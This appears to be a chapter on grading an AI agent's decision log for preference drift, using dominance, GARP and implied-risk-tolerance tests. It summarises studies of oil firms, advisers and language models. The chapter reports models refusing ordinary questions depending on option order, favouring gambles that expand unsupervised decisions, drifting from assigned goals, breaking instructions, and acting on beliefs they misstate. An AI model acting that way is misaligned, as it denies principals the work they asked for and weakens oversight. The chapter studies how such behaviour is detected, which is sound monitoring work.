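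Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, applied the method to the 50 largest US-based oil companies over the years 1983 to 2002. Companies don't publish the details of individual prospects, so Walls used their annual filings to reconstruct a typical project and the number of projects each company chose. He then treated the exploration budget as the certainty equivalent of those projects. If their combined payoff has mean μ and variance σ², and roughly follows a bell curve, the implied tolerance is

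T = σ² / 2(μ − CE).

Suppose a company's projects have an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and the company budgets $6 million for them. Its implied risk tolerance is 400/(2 × 4), or $50 million. But if the true expected value was $12 million, the tolerance was only $33 million. The budget also shows only that the projects were worth at least $6 million to the company. If it would have paid up to $8 million for the original projects, its tolerance was $100 million. Such estimates are better for ranking companies than for measuring any one company's tolerance precisely.

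Walls found an average implied tolerance of $15.4 million for projects in the United States and $26.0 million for projects abroad. Chevron's figures were $5 million and $29 million. A company that followed a single exponential utility function would have the same tolerance in both places. Walls accepts that his method produced part of the gap, since foreign projects tend to be larger and riskier. Similarly, if an agent's attitude to risk doesn't exactly fit the exponential formula, its implied tolerance could rise if the firm's suppliers began offering larger contracts in June, even if its values stayed the same. A grader can guard against this by comparing gambles of similar size from before and after June.

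Larger companies had larger tolerances, so Walls divided each company's implied tolerance by the tolerance predicted from its size. Companies with a ratio above 2.5 earned an average return of 8.2% on their exploration and production assets, while those with a ratio of 0.5 or less earned 2.5%. Walls concludes that most companies were too cautious, which agrees with Smith's argument that large companies state tolerances that are too low.

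The link between implied risk tolerance and profit may have other explanations. A company that knows its prospects are better than its filings suggest will budget more for them, which raises its implied tolerance, and will then earn more. Companies that took big risks and lost may also have dropped out of the 50 largest. A grader with a complete log has better evidence than Walls had, because the log includes the odds the agent used for each gamble.

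The people who make a company's decisions may have different attitudes to risk. In *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Walls cites earlier research suggesting that lower-level managers are typically more cautious than those at the top. A company's implied risk tolerance could therefore change because a different manager was signing the contracts. If several agents, or several versions of one agent, write to the same log, the grader should estimate a separate range of risk tolerance for each.

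### Financial advisers and their clients

Financial advisers resemble AI agents more closely than oil companies or shoppers do, because they help choose investments for people who have stated a risk tolerance. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients to find out what determined the risky share, the proportion of a client's portfolio in equities.

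Clients who reported the least risk tolerance held an average of 40% in risky assets, and those who reported the most held 80%. But stated tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the other recorded characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation between clients. When Foerster and colleagues also allowed each adviser to have a typical level of risk, they could explain 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk-taking to one at the 75th raised the risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and the most tolerant clients.

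Because similar clients might choose similar advisers, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had switched advisers, which let them separate each client's lasting habits from each adviser's. The clients' habits explained 30% of the variation, and adding the advisers raised this to 45%. Over half of the advisers also kept their own investments at the firm they worked for, and the risk in these advisers' portfolios was by far the strongest predictor of the risk in their clients' portfolios.

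The advisers may have been responding to things their clients told them that the data don't record, such as a plan to buy a house, which would justify a cautious portfolio. But such plans could explain the pattern only if they differed systematically from one adviser's clients to the next, and the evidence from clients who switched advisers makes that unlikely.

Advisers also changed how much risk people took. New licensing rules introduced outside Quebec in 2001 made households there about 10% less likely to use an adviser. By comparing these households with those in Quebec, Foerster and colleagues estimated that having an adviser raised the share of assets held in risky investments by 30 percentage points among households whose use of an adviser depended on the rules. A portfolio built with an adviser is therefore poor evidence of the person's own risk tolerance, just as bookings that an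 owner merely approved are poor evidence of the owner's preferences.

A consistency test on one client's account would probably miss an adviser who treated every client alike, since each account could be consistent. Comparing the account with the client's stated tolerance would expose the problem for some clients, but not for those whose tolerance matched the adviser's. An auditor who can see the logs of many principals can run a better check by comparing them. If an agent's implied range stays near $60,000 whether the principal stated $25,000 or $100,000, the agent is applying its own default. If the ranges for all of its principals move in the same month, the cause is more likely to be a change in the agent than in any one firm's needs.

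Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money the way they told their clients to. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive funds. Many apparently believed in the bad advice they gave, so looking for conflicts of interest would not have been enough to catch these habits.

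## Experiments with language models and agents

A consistency threshold taken from students suits an AI agent only if language models contradict themselves about as often as students do. In some experiments, the models contradicted themselves far less often, but their consistency scores fell when the researchers reworded the menu or laid out the options differently. The models also had their own attitudes to risk, which instructions only partly changed.

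### Purchases and portfolios

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reports a 2023 test of GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on budgets like those in entries 3 and 5. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The researchers ran this 100 times in each of four domains, and the model's CCEI averaged at least 0.997 in each. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

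The researchers then changed how they quoted prices. The original prompt stated how many units one point would buy, and the new one stated how many points one unit would cost, so the budgets were the same. In another version, the model picked from 11 listed options on the budget line instead of proposing its own division.

| Domain | CCEI, units per point | CCEI, points per unit | CCEI, 11 listed options |
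|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or another | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the new price format, the model almost stopped responding to prices. For the risky assets, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity went from −0.98 to −0.05. People's scores fell too, but by less.

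If the firm's supplier had switched from one format to the other in June, an agent built on this model would have begun to contradict itself then. A grader could mistake that for drift, but the agent's later purchases would also have contradicted one another, which points to error rather than new values. The log should keep the text of each menu as the agent saw it, so the grader can spot a format change.

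Models newer than GPT-3.5 are also sensitive to layout. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. When one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower standard deviation, every model favoured it. If returns are normally distributed, such a portfolio second-order dominates the other. The models' rankings also rarely formed cycles. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857.

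The same models did badly when only the layout changed. When offered two identical portfolios, most of them strongly favoured one position on the menu. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference usually stayed the same and only its strength changed, so the effect alters a model's choice only when the model is close to indifferent. Contradictions of this kind in an agent's log should therefore lose little value, which is another reason to measure how much value a contradiction lost before treating it as a sign of drift.

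The models' perfect dominance scores may overstate how reliably they choose the better option. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results before scoring, while a log contains only the order the agent saw. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested, for example, often missed a 1% discount and favoured the top row of the page. A grader should expect more dominated choices from an agent at work than these scores suggest, particularly where the better option is only slightly better.

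### The dispute over coherent values

A model can be consistent about money just by doing arithmetic, but consistency is harder when outcomes have no price. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. They concluded that the models' preferences were coherent enough to be represented by a utility function, and that larger models were more coherent.

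Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested that conclusion by making the outcomes better or worse. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 original outcomes, forming seven-step ladders, and compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative, so the share of trials in which it picks the ladder outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

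In the slides for MINT's study *Incoherent Values?*, one ladder of outcomes runs from a person feeling faintly content for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The model GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between these outcomes and saving an alligator's life. It chose the person's happiness less often when that happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and less often again at the last step, when it became the most intense of the person's life. The freight agent contradicted itself in a similar way in April, when it abandoned the 12-day carrier just after that carrier had cut its price.

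Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step comparisons never fell. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

The standard is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. If a model's true chances of picking two neighbouring steps were 50% and 60%, and it made 20 independent choices at each, it would pick the better step less often than the worse one about one time in five. But Ajayi and colleagues reduced the randomness in the models' answers as far as the settings allowed, and most of the shares were close to 0% or 100%, so noise probably explains only some of the dips.

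The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ajayi and colleagues found that an outcome's step on the ladder helped to predict a model's choices in about 95% of cases, so the models do respond to how good an outcome is. A utility function can predict most of their choices and still get many individual comparisons wrong. The original finding may be good enough for forecasting what an agent will usually do. But a model with this many reversals will often fail a pass-or-fail test such as GARP, even when the model itself has not changed.

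The evidence that coherence grows with size looks weaker. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the largest with reasoning switched on. Letting the model reason before answering usually helped:

| Model | Comparisons with no dip, reasoning off | Comparisons with no dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
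| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Turning off an agent's reasoning to save money could make its choices much less consistent, so the log should record whether reasoning was on, along with the model's version.

Subject matter also made a large difference. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, an agent might be very consistent about freight but inconsistent about which suppliers treat their workers acceptably.

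In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied GARP itself to moral questions. Each of 39 models answered the same five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, in 161 rounds. In each round, the model picked one of 100 combinations of answers. The combinations followed a budget-like constraint, so changing one answer meant changing another. The list might not include the model's preferred combination, so even a consistent model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's score with the scores of random choices from the same lists.

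Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random records, and the other 32 did not clearly do better than random choice. About two models would score that high by luck, and seven or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time if the results are independent. So some of the models probably have fairly stable moral preferences.

Seror also mixed choices from the seven successful models and sorted the models into groups whose choices satisfied GARP together. Depending on the pair, two models ended up in the same group 24% to 48% of the time. If a vendor replaces one model with another, the agent's old and new choices may well contradict each other, even though each model is fairly consistent on its own.

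### Stated probabilities and the choices that follow

A grader can correctly infer an agent's risk tolerance from the probabilities in its log only if the agent acted on those probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state, using four medical tasks and four model configurations, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The model estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate session, with the same evidence, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

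If a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of illness, and that figure sums up everything the model used, its decisions about them should not help an observer predict which of them are ill. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions did contain additional information, so something in the evidence had affected the models' decisions but not their stated probabilities.

The discrepancy was small for the better models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Yamin and colleagues found a clear increase in nine of the 16 combinations and a clear violation in only one.

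Even a small difference between the probability an agent logs and the one it acts on can change the implied range. If the agent logged a 50% chance of winning in entry 2 but acted on a belief of 45%, its refusal would imply a tolerance of at most $44,400, not the $31,200 calculated from the log. The grader's range would then be too narrow, even though the agent hadn't tried to hide anything. Yamin and colleagues add that their tests cannot detect a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

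### The move towards risk neutrality

If a principal states no risk tolerance, the agent has to use some risk attitude of its own. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Rethink Priorities, measured this default attitude in language models. In the basic task, a model chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) or nothing, with equal chances, and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked each question 50 times and took the sure amount at which the model switched away from the gamble as its certainty equivalent.

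OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to risk neutrality with each version tested. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model would score about 9.5, because it would take the gamble over nine sure tokens and be indifferent at ten. Under exponential utility, GPT-4.1's average corresponds to a risk tolerance of about 20 tokens, the same as the prize.

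But a model with that score may not be risk-neutral. Any risk tolerance above about 50 tokens would produce the same choices, because an agent with a fixed tolerance is nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are much smaller than that tolerance. An agent that correctly applied the firm's tolerance of $25,000 would look risk-neutral in a test with $20 prizes.

The next experiment varied the stakes of gambles that paid half or one and a half times their expected value, with equal chances. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid a gamble worth $10 on average, and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

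No fixed risk tolerance fits the figures for Opus 5 and Gemini. Under exponential utility, giving up 5% to avoid risk at $10 implies a tolerance of about $25, and giving up 15% at $10 million implies about $8 million. A person with a tolerance of $25 would give up almost half the value of the larger gamble to avoid it. If a firm let one of these models apply its own attitude to risk to gambles of very different sizes, the implied range would be empty from the first week. As with the oil companies, the grader should compare gambles of similar size before treating an empty range as a sign of drift.

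Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more risk-neutral because they more often compute the expected value and act on it. As evidence, they note that older models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to reason or showed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. The researchers also had two other language models review the explanations for 13,538 choices that did not maximise expected value. The older models had usually calculated the expected value correctly but then gave more weight to some detail of the story. Newer models were more likely to ignore the story. Among GPT's choices that did maximise expected value, the share of explanations that never mentioned the story rose from 35% to 93%. A model's explanation may not reflect how it actually decided, so these explanations are at most supporting evidence.

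Risk neutrality would be a poor default for the firm in the log, because a risk-neutral agent would accept the gambles in entries 2 and 6, which the firm's stated risk tolerance rules out.

Some models did not follow the trend. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious than their predecessors in purely numerical gambles. Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models and also less stable. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens across repeats of the same prompt, against at most 0.034 for the three other leading models in that test. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of them, but its larger standard deviation means it was the least stable.) The model's certainty equivalent also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts in one prompt or in separate prompts.

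Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a task about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A log needs a separate code for refusals, because if it recorded them as declined gambles, the grader would infer a very low risk tolerance from a reaction to the order of the options.

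### Predictability and good judgement

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models' risk tolerance depends on the situation. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 tokens when playing for itself and 7.98 when playing for a person. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 and 7.76, respectively. GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models showed no meaningful difference between the two cases. In 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or a transit plan, most models were close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six.

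Consistency of this kind makes an agent easier to predict. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before giving it the whole portfolio. If the model becomes more cautious as the sums grow, the trial is a poor guide to how it will manage the portfolio. A grader faces the same problem when using a log of hundreds of small gambles to predict how the agent would handle a large one.

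Someone who decides well on another person's behalf may have good reason to be more cautious in some situations. One scenario asked the models to manage teachers' retirement savings by choosing between a steady fund and one that might do much better or much worse. Opus 5 often chose the steady fund even when its expected return was lower, explaining that the pensions were fixed promises and that a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily recover from it. This was also the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse.

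A model that always maximises the expected number can also consistently misjudge the value of what that number measures. In the autonomy task, the gamble gave an AI system an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. They treated unsupervised decisions as something to maximise, although nothing in the prompt indicated that anyone wanted more of them. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed option even when it was 14, reasoning that oversight catches its mistakes.

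A grader should use the firm's instructions to decide whether the agent's caution may vary between contexts. If the firm stated one risk tolerance for everything, an agent that is more cautious with pensions than with freight has departed from its instructions. If the firm wants different degrees of caution, it can state a tolerance for each type of decision, and the grader can work out a separate implied range for each. If the firm stated no tolerance, variation between contexts is not an error. A change within one context, while the stakes and instructions stay the same, is better evidence of drift.

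*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found more stability across tasks. The study gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. At each point, the model or person first rated how risky the situation was and then chose how cautiously to act. Together, the two responses help show whether a model failed to notice a danger or noticed it and accepted it.

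Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks when they leave Grok 4 out, but leaving out one of only six models changes the result a great deal. With all six included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

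A stable ranking would also be of limited use to a grader, because one model can be more cautious than another in every task even if both become much bolder when they move from patients to investments. A firm could use the rankings to choose between models, but not to predict whether an agent that accepts a certain risk with a drone would accept a comparable one with money.

### Assigned attitudes to risk

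Checking decisions against a stated risk tolerance is most useful if models can follow an instruction to adopt one. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability with the four medical tasks. They told each model how much weight to give to missing an illness, diagnosing one that wasn't there, and declining to decide. Then they worked out the weights that best explained the model's decisions and compared them with the ones they had assigned.

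The comparison is much like the one between an implied and a stated risk tolerance. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the model must give a yes-or-no diagnosis, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A model that acts as if the ratio were two will diagnose it only above 33%. The two ratios lead to different decisions only for patients whose probability of illness is between 20% and 33%, just as a change in risk tolerance changes decisions only for gambles whose break-even tolerance is between the old and new values.

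The models usually moved towards the assigned costs, but many stopped short, some went too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. With high reasoning, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close to the target. So if an agent's implied risk tolerance has differed from the stated one since the first week, the most likely explanation may be that the model never fully followed the instruction.

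An agent's own account of its risk tolerance should not count as evidence that it applied that tolerance, so its decisions still need checking. Yamin and colleagues had models describe the costs they would apply, and the descriptions matched only 24% to 58% of the models' decisions. Costs inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. This comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the descriptions still matched poorly.

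Giving the models the correct probability in the prompt made their decisions much more consistent, with 90% to 99% now matching the inferred costs. It also raised the inferred cost of leaving a case undecided, and the models became less willing to do so. Similarly, if a firm installs a new forecasting tool that starts giving an agent probabilities, the agent's implied preferences may shift even though nobody has changed its instructions or its model.

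Training may set a model's risk aversion better than instructions do. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the targets. A close match is convincing only if the test includes gambles near the break-even point for the target level, like the ones Dhoot and colleagues added to their test.

### Drift during long runs

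In most of these experiments, the model answered each question in a fresh session, so it had no earlier behaviour to drift from. The researchers also designed the decisions, and none applied GARP or an implied range to the log of an agent doing ordinary work for a firm. The experiments on goal drift come closer, because they follow an agent through a long series of actions.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a simulated stock market a goal in their standing instructions, then put them under pressure to pursue a competing one. All the models drifted to some extent. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words. The researchers measured drift by comparing the agents' actions with the assigned goal, so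 one can only infer what the three tests would have found.

Suppose a firm tells its trading agent to hold funds with low emissions. In March the agent chooses a fund that returns 4% and emits 10 tonnes of carbon over one that returns 6% and emits 50 tonnes. By June it has drifted towards profit and chooses the higher-emission fund.

If the firm's only aim is low emissions, the cleaner fund dominates the dirtier one, and the grader can flag the June choice immediately. If the firm also wants good returns but has not said how much return it would give up to avoid a tonne of carbon, neither fund dominates the other. The agent then contradicts itself only if its June choice conflicts with its March choice. The two conflict if the cleaner fund now returns 5% and the agent still takes the dirtier one at 6%. If the dirtier fund now returns 8%, both choices could come from the same stable preferences.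 The risk-tolerance test would find nothing in either case because the returns in this example are certain.

The follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that newer models mostly resisted this kind of pressure when they started from a clean record. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many carried on in the same direction. This would be easy to miss in a log, because the new agent's entries could be perfectly consistent with one another and with the last few entries of the agent it replaced. Any contradiction would be between the weaker agent's early choices and everything that came later. A grader who examined only the current model's entries would pass it, while one who pooled both agents' entries might find the change but date it to before the new model took over.

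Both conclusions would be correct but incomplete. The newer model did not change, but it is also not doing what the principal asked. To find the fault in the new agent's entries, the grader would have to compare them with the assigned goal or with choices the principal made. The result also suggests that firms replacing the model behind an agent could, as a precaution, run the new model for a while on the same menus without the old history and see whether its choices differ.

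*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to break an instruction when it conflicted with values such as security and privacy than when it agreed with them. Pressure from their environment and a longer history made violations more common.

| Type of drift | Dominance | GARP | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading agent shifts to a competing goal | Catches it if the stated goal is enough to rank the options | Catches it only if later menus conflict with earlier choices | Catches it only if the agent starts accepting or declining different gambles |
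| A new agent continues a drifted history | As above | Misses it in the new agent's own entries, may catch it in the pooled record | Catches it if the gambles are outside the stated tolerance, even without earlier entries |
| A coding agent breaks an instruction that conflicts with security | Catches it if the instruction ranks the options | Probably misses it, because few coding decisions offer comparable menus | Misses it unless the log describes the options as gambles |

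These verdicts are inferences from how the tests work. They suggest that the dominance test would catch the most cases, provided the grader uses the principal's stated goal to decide what counts as better. If the grader assumes only that more money is better, the test would miss all three. The coding case also shows why a human needs to review detected violations. An agent that encrypts passwords after being told to store them unencrypted has broken an instruction, but the principal may be glad that it did.

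An auditor could not tell from a single firm's log that the drift is one-sided. An agent told to put security first might do so for a year because it favours security anyway. To learn whether the agent is following its instructions or its own inclination, the auditor would need logs from firms that gave the opposite instruction, or a few test decisions that include that instruction.

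## Turning the tests into a grading procedure

Each of the three tests can miss a change that another would reveal, and each can fail for innocent reasons. A grader can combine them by starting with the checks that need least from the principal and saving the expensive analysis for decisions that remain unexplained:

1. Check that each entry records the menu, the date, the instructions in force, and the payoffs, prices and probabilities the agent had when it chose. Set incomplete entries aside and count them, because a sudden rise in their number also needs explaining.
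2. Screen every choice for dominance, using the attributes that the principal has said count.
3. Work out the break-even tolerance of each gamble the agent accepted or declined, and compare the implied range with the stated tolerance. Ignore gambles too small to matter.
4. Test the remaining choices for contradictions, first within each period and context and then across periods. Simulate random and drifting agents on the same menus to find out what a pass is worth.
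5. Add choices that the principal made, or approved after seeing the whole menu, and note when the agent's choices begin to conflict with them.
6. Look for an innocent cause of each failure, such as a hedge or a supplier's limit. Send whatever is still unexplained to a fuller expected-value analysis.

| Test | What it needs | What it spares the grader | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
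|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The menu, with payoffs and probabilities or attribute scores | Utilities and trade-offs between attributes | A better option was available, if the log is complete | Whether the agent made the right trade-offs |
| Implied range | Accepted and declined gambles with their probabilities, and a stated tolerance | A separate utility for every sum of money | The agent exceeded or fell short of the stated tolerance, or applied no single one | Any other tolerance inside the implied range |
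| Contradictions within a period | Prices and purchases, or menus with an agreed ordering | Probabilities and values | A slip, or a rule that fits no utility function | Whether consistent choices serve the principal |
| Contradictions across periods | The same, with dates | The same | A possible change in values, needs or information | Changes that the menus never exposed |
| Pooling with the principal | The principal's own dated choices on similar menus | The principal's value for every outcome | No single utility function fits both sets of choices | Menus that neither has faced |
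| Fuller analysis | Every probability and value for the decision | Nothing | How much expected utility the agent gave up | Mistakes in the figures supplied |

If only 20 decisions in a history of 200 reach the last step, the grader needs about a tenth of the probabilities and values needed for a full grade. The grader should also send a random sample of clean decisions to the last step, because an agent that has competently pursued the wrong aims from the start may pass every earlier step. If one clean decision in ten were seriously wrong, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

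The computing in step 4 takes about three milliseconds per record, according to PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation of a software library for these tests. Its example records come from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, which handled business cases such as job applications. For each case, the model chose from 15 menus of two or three actions, drawn from the same five actions. A random chooser would pass the strong axiom on those menus about once in 2,000 attempts, while the model passed in 74% of the job-screening records and 92% of the records about system alerts. In one failure, it chose a phone interview over putting a candidate on hold, but chose the hold when rejection was also on the menu. In some content-moderation cases, it refused every mild action on the menu and named a harsher one that wasn't there. The software counted that as a contradiction,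 which is another reason to record refusals separately.

In step 6, the grader should find out whether the agent misjudged the odds or gave the outcomes the wrong weight. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT Health in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. In an earlier study, this consumer service had sent only 48% of emergency patients to hospital. They asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and in a separate session for a recommendation. The model ranked patients by risk very well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no more needless referrals. Much of the service's poor record therefore probably came from excessive reluctance to refer, which a clearer instruction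 could correct. But the model's probabilities should have allowed the service to catch more emergencies than it did at the same rate of needless referrals, and changing the weights would not fix that. The researchers couldn't test the service itself, so the diagnosis is tentative.

### The verdict on the six-entry log

The log has what steps 1 to 4 require. In step 2, the grader faults entry 4, which cost the firm an expected $5. In step 3, entries 1 and 2 fit the stated tolerance of $25,000, but entry 6 was as bad as giving away about $13,300. In step 4, the purchases in entries 3 and 5 contradict each other, with a CCEI of 0.8. But the entries before entry 4 don't conflict with one another, and neither do the entries after it. The grader can't carry out step 5 because the log contains no choices by the firm's owner.

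The grader finds one isolated error, in entry 4, followed by a shift in both spending and risk-taking. The agent began to favour service B and to accept risks that the firm had told it to decline. Entry 6 was wrong by the firm's stated standard unless it hedged another contract. The grader can conclude only that at least one of the purchases was wrong, assuming the firm's needs stayed the same.

The grader could find out which one by asking the owner two questions, without fully valuing either service. In entry 3, the agent bought 8 A and 4 B when it could have bought 6 A and 8 B with the same money, so it gained two units of A and gave up four of B. In entry 5, it bought 4 A and 8 B when it could have bought 8 A and 6 B, so it gained two units of B and gave up four of A. The grader should ask the owner whether each exchange was worth making. An owner who prefers more of each service to less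 can't consistently say yes to both, and a no to either one means that purchase was bad.

### How little six entries can prove

The verdict is the simplest reading of the log, but a careless agent with constant values could have produced the same entries. Suppose the grader, before reading the log, gave a 1% probability to a shift in values at this point. A stable agent would have had to slip on entry 6 and on at least one of entries 3 and 5. If it slips on 5% of its decisions, the probability of that is about 0.5%, so a shift is about twice as likely. If it slips on 10%, the probability is 1.9%, so the slips are about twice as likely as a shift. Entry 4 suggests that this agent does slip, but six entries are too few to tell whether its rate is nearer 5% or 10%. The dates add little evidence of a shift, because a single date of change would fit two contradictions in random order two times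 in three.

A few more entries could show whether the agent has changed. Suppose the slip rate is 10% and the agent meets a gamble like entry 6 again. An agent that has changed would accept it nine times in ten and a stable one only once in ten, so each acceptance multiplies the odds of a shift by nine. Two acceptances would raise those odds from 1:2 to about 40:1. A single refusal would instead lower them to 1:18, and entry 6 would look like a slip. These figures assume that slips are independent, so acceptances weeks apart and with different suppliers would be stronger evidence.

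For the purchases, the most useful new entry would be one at entry 3's prices, because it would help show whether the agent still buys more of the costlier service or now favours B. The firm's other records could also overturn the verdict. If they showed both a project that needed service B and a contract that entry 6 hedged, only the $5 error would remain.

### Andrews's proposal

Developers can also run the same tests on an agent before it starts work. Andrews proposes computing a penalty from a model's choices on invented problems, without needing labelled answers. The penalty is zero when some set of beliefs and preferences could explain all the choices. Developers could report the penalty as a score or subtract it from the reward during training.

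Andrews builds the proposal on "if and only if" theorems. One direction guarantees that a rational agent always passes the test. Many informal checks of rationality also guarantee this, including comparing purchases in pairs, which can miss longer cycles. The other direction guarantees that some objective explains any set of answers that passes. If training removed every violation from a set of answers, the developer would know that some objective fitted them all, without having had to choose it.

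The simplest of the theorems, by Bruno de Finetti, says that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no set of bets at the corresponding odds guarantees the bettor a profit. Suppose the freight agent logs a 30% chance that a ship arrives late and a 60% chance that it doesn't. At those odds, a bet that returns 50 cents if the ship is late costs 15 cents, and one that returns 50 cents if it isn't costs 30 cents. Someone who buys both pays 45 cents and collects 50 whether or not the ship is late. Counting each bet's 50-cent return as its stake, the penalty is 0.05 per dollar staked. A grader can run this check on an agent's logged probabilities before using them in the other tests.

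For purchases, Andrews uses Afriat's theorem and a penalty of 1 − CCEI, which is 0.2 for entries 3 and 5. Exact ties can hide a violation from the CCEI, but Andrews proves a lemma that rules them out in designed tests. It assumes that the program draws each round's prices independently from a continuous range, that the model spends its whole budget, and that each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. The proof has two steps:

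- For a tie between rounds t and s, the prices must satisfy pₜ·xₛ = wₜ, where wₜ is the budget in round t. With two goods, those prices form a line. A random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on it, and there are only finitely many pairs of rounds.
- Without ties, every link in a cycle of contradictions is strict. Let ρ be the largest ratio, among the links, of the other bundle's cost to the budget. Then ρ is below 1, and the cycle survives at any factor above ρ, so the CCEI is at most ρ.

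An agent that remembers earlier rounds breaks the third assumption, because it could choose a bundle that creates a tie and so hides a violation. A developer should clear the model's memory between rounds or also run GARP.

For gambles with unknown odds, Andrews adapts Echenique and Saito's test. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it still exceeds the other after being multiplied by a factor. E is the largest factor at which the choices pass, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the earlier example of tickets on two events, the agent bought 8 A and 4 B and later 7 A and 8 B. Every contradiction in those choices depends on 8 counting as larger than 7. It stops counting as larger at a factor of 7/8, because 8 × 7/8 is 7, so E is 7/8 and the penalty is 0.125. The penalty is zero exactly when the choices pass with no factor applied, whether or not there are ties.

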